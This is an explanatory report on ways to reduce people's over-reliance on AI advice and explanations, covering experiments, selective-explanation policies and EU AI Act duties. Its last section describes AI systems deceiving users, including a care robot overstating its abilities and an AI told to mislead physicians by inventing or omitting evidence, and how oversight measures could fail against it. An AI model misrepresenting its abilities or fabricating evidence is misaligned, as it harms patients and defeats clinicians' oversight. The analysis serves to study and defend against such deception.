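In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged skin cancer cases, and 397 of their 750 first answers (53%) were right. After they saw the AI's prediction, accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on all three cases it got wrong. On two of those three, more than half of the participants had first answered correctly. The study looked at ways of presenting the AI's uncertainty, so it is more evidence about wrong advice than about mistaken explanations.

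People who answered first in Xu and colleagues' skin study deferred to the AI less, but they were no more accurate in the end.

Forcing steps also take time in every case, including the majority in which the AI is right. The extra time is easier to justify when diagnosing cancer than when estimating the price of a car.

### The AI's record on similar cases

Users could judge advice better if they knew how often the AI is right. But they can't use its overall accuracy to decide which advice to doubt, because that figure is the same for every case. For example, if an AI is right on 90% of ordinary pictures and 50% of unusual ones, and one picture in ten is unusual, its overall accuracy is 86%. A user who sees "86%" beside an unusual picture will trust the AI far too much.

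In an experiment with 272 people, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Confidence Scores*, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Describing its performance on similar past cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better.

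It may still be worth telling people an AI's overall accuracy when they expect too much of it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people with a poor AI recovered once they learned how accurate it was. Gurney and colleagues compared descriptions of the AI's performance, so their result doesn't show whether a bad record would outweigh a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

The method also needs enough similar earlier cases. If an AI was right on seven of ten cases, its true accuracy on cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Rare diseases, where a warning would be most useful, have the fewest earlier cases.

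### Evidence that users can open

Another remedy is to put the evidence next to the claim. Warren and colleagues had 208 people check eight claims each with an LLM's help. The LLM called each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents on the same screen, then use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

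| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right verdicts used** | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| **Wrong verdicts used** | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| **Opened all the evidence** | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, presumably because doing so seemed unnecessary. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That may be true, but when the verdict came with reasons, people's use of wrong verdicts rose by 4.0 points and their use of right ones by 3.3. Other experiments found effects of about that size, which this experiment could easily have failed to detect.

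Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Jain and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence. People resisted the AI's errors much better when they saw only search results and quotes than when they also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

Where the evidence appears probably matters too. Warren and colleagues report that people in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on at least one of the AI's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the newer study, almost everyone opened at least one document, perhaps because the documents were already on the screen.

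Readers can catch a mistaken explanation by opening the source document if the two disagree. This helps less when the explanation quotes the document accurately but leaves something out. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that misrepresented a quotation, which originally applied only to badly placed windmills and added that one at a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. An AI could quote a source selectively in the same way, and Warren and colleagues warn that such evidence could be very persuasive.

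### Warnings and training

Warnings are meant to make people suspicious, while training is meant to teach them what to be suspicious of. In the experiment on dark and light cells, warning people about AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but the AI gave no explanations.

A general warning doesn't tell people which advice is wrong, so it could also make them reject good advice. Some people already reject too much of it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) studied whether practice at debugging an AI system would help people rely on it appropriately. Participants estimated that the AI was right on about 58% of tasks, when it was right on 80%. They got 64% of the tasks right with its help, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice. Training that mostly shows an AI's faults could lead these people to reject even more good advice.

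The physicians in the Lahore trial had been trained to evaluate AI output, but errors planted in it still lowered their scores. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people logic, which might help them spot arguments that don't support their conclusions. It wouldn't help with a valid argument from a false premise, because the user would have to know or look up whether the premise is true.

### A second opinion

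A second adviser can reveal errors that the first adviser's explanation hides. Suppose two advisers each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are unrelated. The second will disagree with 16 of the first one's 20 errors. The two will agree on 68 cases and be right in 94% of those.

However, the second adviser will also wrongly dispute 16 of the first one's right answers. The user then has to settle 32 disagreements, and the first adviser was right in half of them.

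This depends on the advisers making different errors. A copy of the first system would catch none of its errors, and its agreement would only add false confidence, as happened in the used-car study when one model gave matching verdicts. Asking the same chatbot to defend its answer isn't a second opinion either, as the Boston consultants found.

Palod and colleagues ran the closest test on mistaken explanations. In their small experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides.

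### Showing fewer explanations

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only where they are likely to help. One policy shows them when the AI's confidence is above 85%, and another shows them only to less competent users. They simulated both policies using the results from their medical students, but didn't test either on people. They compared the policies with an ideal in which explanations appear only when the AI is right.

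This table gives their estimates of each policy's benefit, compared with never explaining the advice. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Who sees explanations | Share of the ideal, according to the paper | Gain in accuracy where shown (points) | Share of cases | Gain over all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone, always** | 52% | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| **Everyone, when the AI is confident** | 70% | 4.4 | 52% | 2.3 |
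| **Less competent users only** | 75% | 4.7 | 50% | 2.4 |
| **Ideal: only when the AI is right** | 100% | 6.3 | 73% | 4.6 |

The paper's percentages appear to compare only the cases in which an explanation is shown. Over all cases, the ranking reverses, with explaining everything achieving about 71% of the ideal and each selective policy about half. The selective policies do worse because more competent students, and students in cases where the AI was less confident, also gained a little from explanations on average, so withholding explanations from all of them loses more benefit than the harm it prevents.

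Even without this correction, the advantage of the selective policies could be due to chance, since the 4.7-point gain has a standard error of 2.1. The paper's money figures also look wrong. It values the competence policy at $2.59 billion a year, but its assumptions of 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and a cost of $11,000 per error give about $259 billion.

Withholding explanations only from competent students who were unsure of themselves might still help, because they were the only group whose accuracy fell overall. But this would raise average accuracy by less than 0.4 points, and a hospital would first have to identify the doctors who fit that description.

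The simulation also assumes that people respond to explanations the same way whether they see them occasionally or every time. But a doctor who learns that explanations appear only when the AI is confident might take each one as a sign that the AI is right.

The AI's confidence was nearly useless for filtering its advice, which was right 74.4% of the time when confidence was above the threshold and 73.4% of the time overall. Software that predicts the user's behavior can also be wrong. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes a system that predicts whether a cue about the AI's reliability will change what the user does. One participant stopped relying on the AI after seeing it fail several times. The system still predicted a 96% chance that this person would rely on it, possibly because the AI usually did well on images with a blue background.

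Another objection is that people need explanations to contest decisions. Khanna and colleagues accept that explanations help with audits, appeals and finding bias. Without explanations, the loan officers in Chan's experiment would not have seen the bias that made them more likely to override the AI.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, so its rules depend partly on the stakes. It bans some practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure from some others, and leaves systems with little or no risk unregulated (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

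A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A program that scores loan applicants is therefore likely to be high-risk, as are many diagnostic tools, but a program that estimates used-car prices probably isn't.

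These categories depend on a system's intended use, not on the consequences of a particular decision. A system used for loans is in the same category whether the loan is small or ruinous. A general chatbot may fall outside these categories even when someone asks it whether a mole is cancer.

Three articles of the Act matter most for explanations.

| | Whom it serves | What it requires | Applies from |
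|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 13** | Organisations that use the system | Output they can interpret, with instructions | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
| **Article 14** | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them oversee it effectively | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
| **Article 86** | People affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements | August 2026 on paper (Annex III only) |

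An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the later dates for the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

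The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for organisations to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately." The system's instructions must state its accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Performance for specific groups is closer to the information that helped people in Gurney and colleagues' experiment. But the article requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", so a system could apparently comply without giving a reason for each answer. Khanna and colleagues blur this distinction when they call the policy of explaining everything an "EU AI Act mandate".

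The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing an AI system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This is close to a duty to warn, and it has the same limits as any general warning.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people, such as rejected borrowers, a right to an explanation of an individual decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation that made the decision has to provide the explanation. Article 86 doesn't cover the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, so a patient can't use it to demand an explanation of a diagnosis made with one. It also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that European data protection law sometimes does.

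It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone the article, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the right in the article depends on that definition.

An explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision, too late to mislead the decision-maker. A bank could therefore hide the AI's reasons from a loan officer and still give them to the borrower, which partly answers the objection about contesting decisions. But the officer would lose the chance to notice bias before refusing the loan, and the explanation could still mislead the borrower, like the one that hid the bail model's use of race and gender.

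### When the AI is told to mislead

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't help a doctor recognize a deceptive explanation.

In *Deception in clinical large language models*, Reddy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose more practical safeguards. They use "deception" for any case in which a model misrepresents its reasoning or abilities, even without human-like intent. For example, a care robot in nursing facilities claimed it could set medication reminders when it couldn't. Much of what they describe is closer to an unfaithful explanation, because nobody told the model to mislead.

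Proposed safeguards against deception by LLMs in health care start before a model goes on sale. Clinicians and safety researchers would try to provoke deceptive behaviour, and someone would verify what the model can really do. After the sale, hospitals would keep audit trails, systems would prompt users to get a second opinion, and regulators would continue to monitor the product. These proposals are untested, and no figures exist for how often LLMs deceive people in health care.

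Testing a model before sale can show how it usually behaves, but it can't reveal instructions that someone adds later. The model that Barrit and colleagues used could have passed such a test when given its helpful instructions. An audit trail that includes the instructions could expose the change, but only if intruders can't edit the trail and someone reads it.

A record of accuracy on similar cases has the same weakness, because a record the AI earned under honest instructions would make its dishonest advice more believable. Showing explanations only when the AI is confident would fail too, because an AI instructed to mislead can report any level of confidence.

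Links to evidence would help readers catch some lies. A physician could expose the invented electromyogram by looking for it in the patient's file. But no link leads to a test result the AI left out, so the physician would need to read the file itself.

Deciding first should still help, particularly if the AI can't see the physician's answer and tailor its arguments to it.

A second opinion looks like the most promising defence against deception, although Barrit and colleagues didn't test one. The second adviser should see the original case but not the first AI's argument, so that it can notice omissions as well as false claims. A second opinion would offer little protection if it relied on the first AI's summary, or if an intruder could rewrite both systems' instructions.
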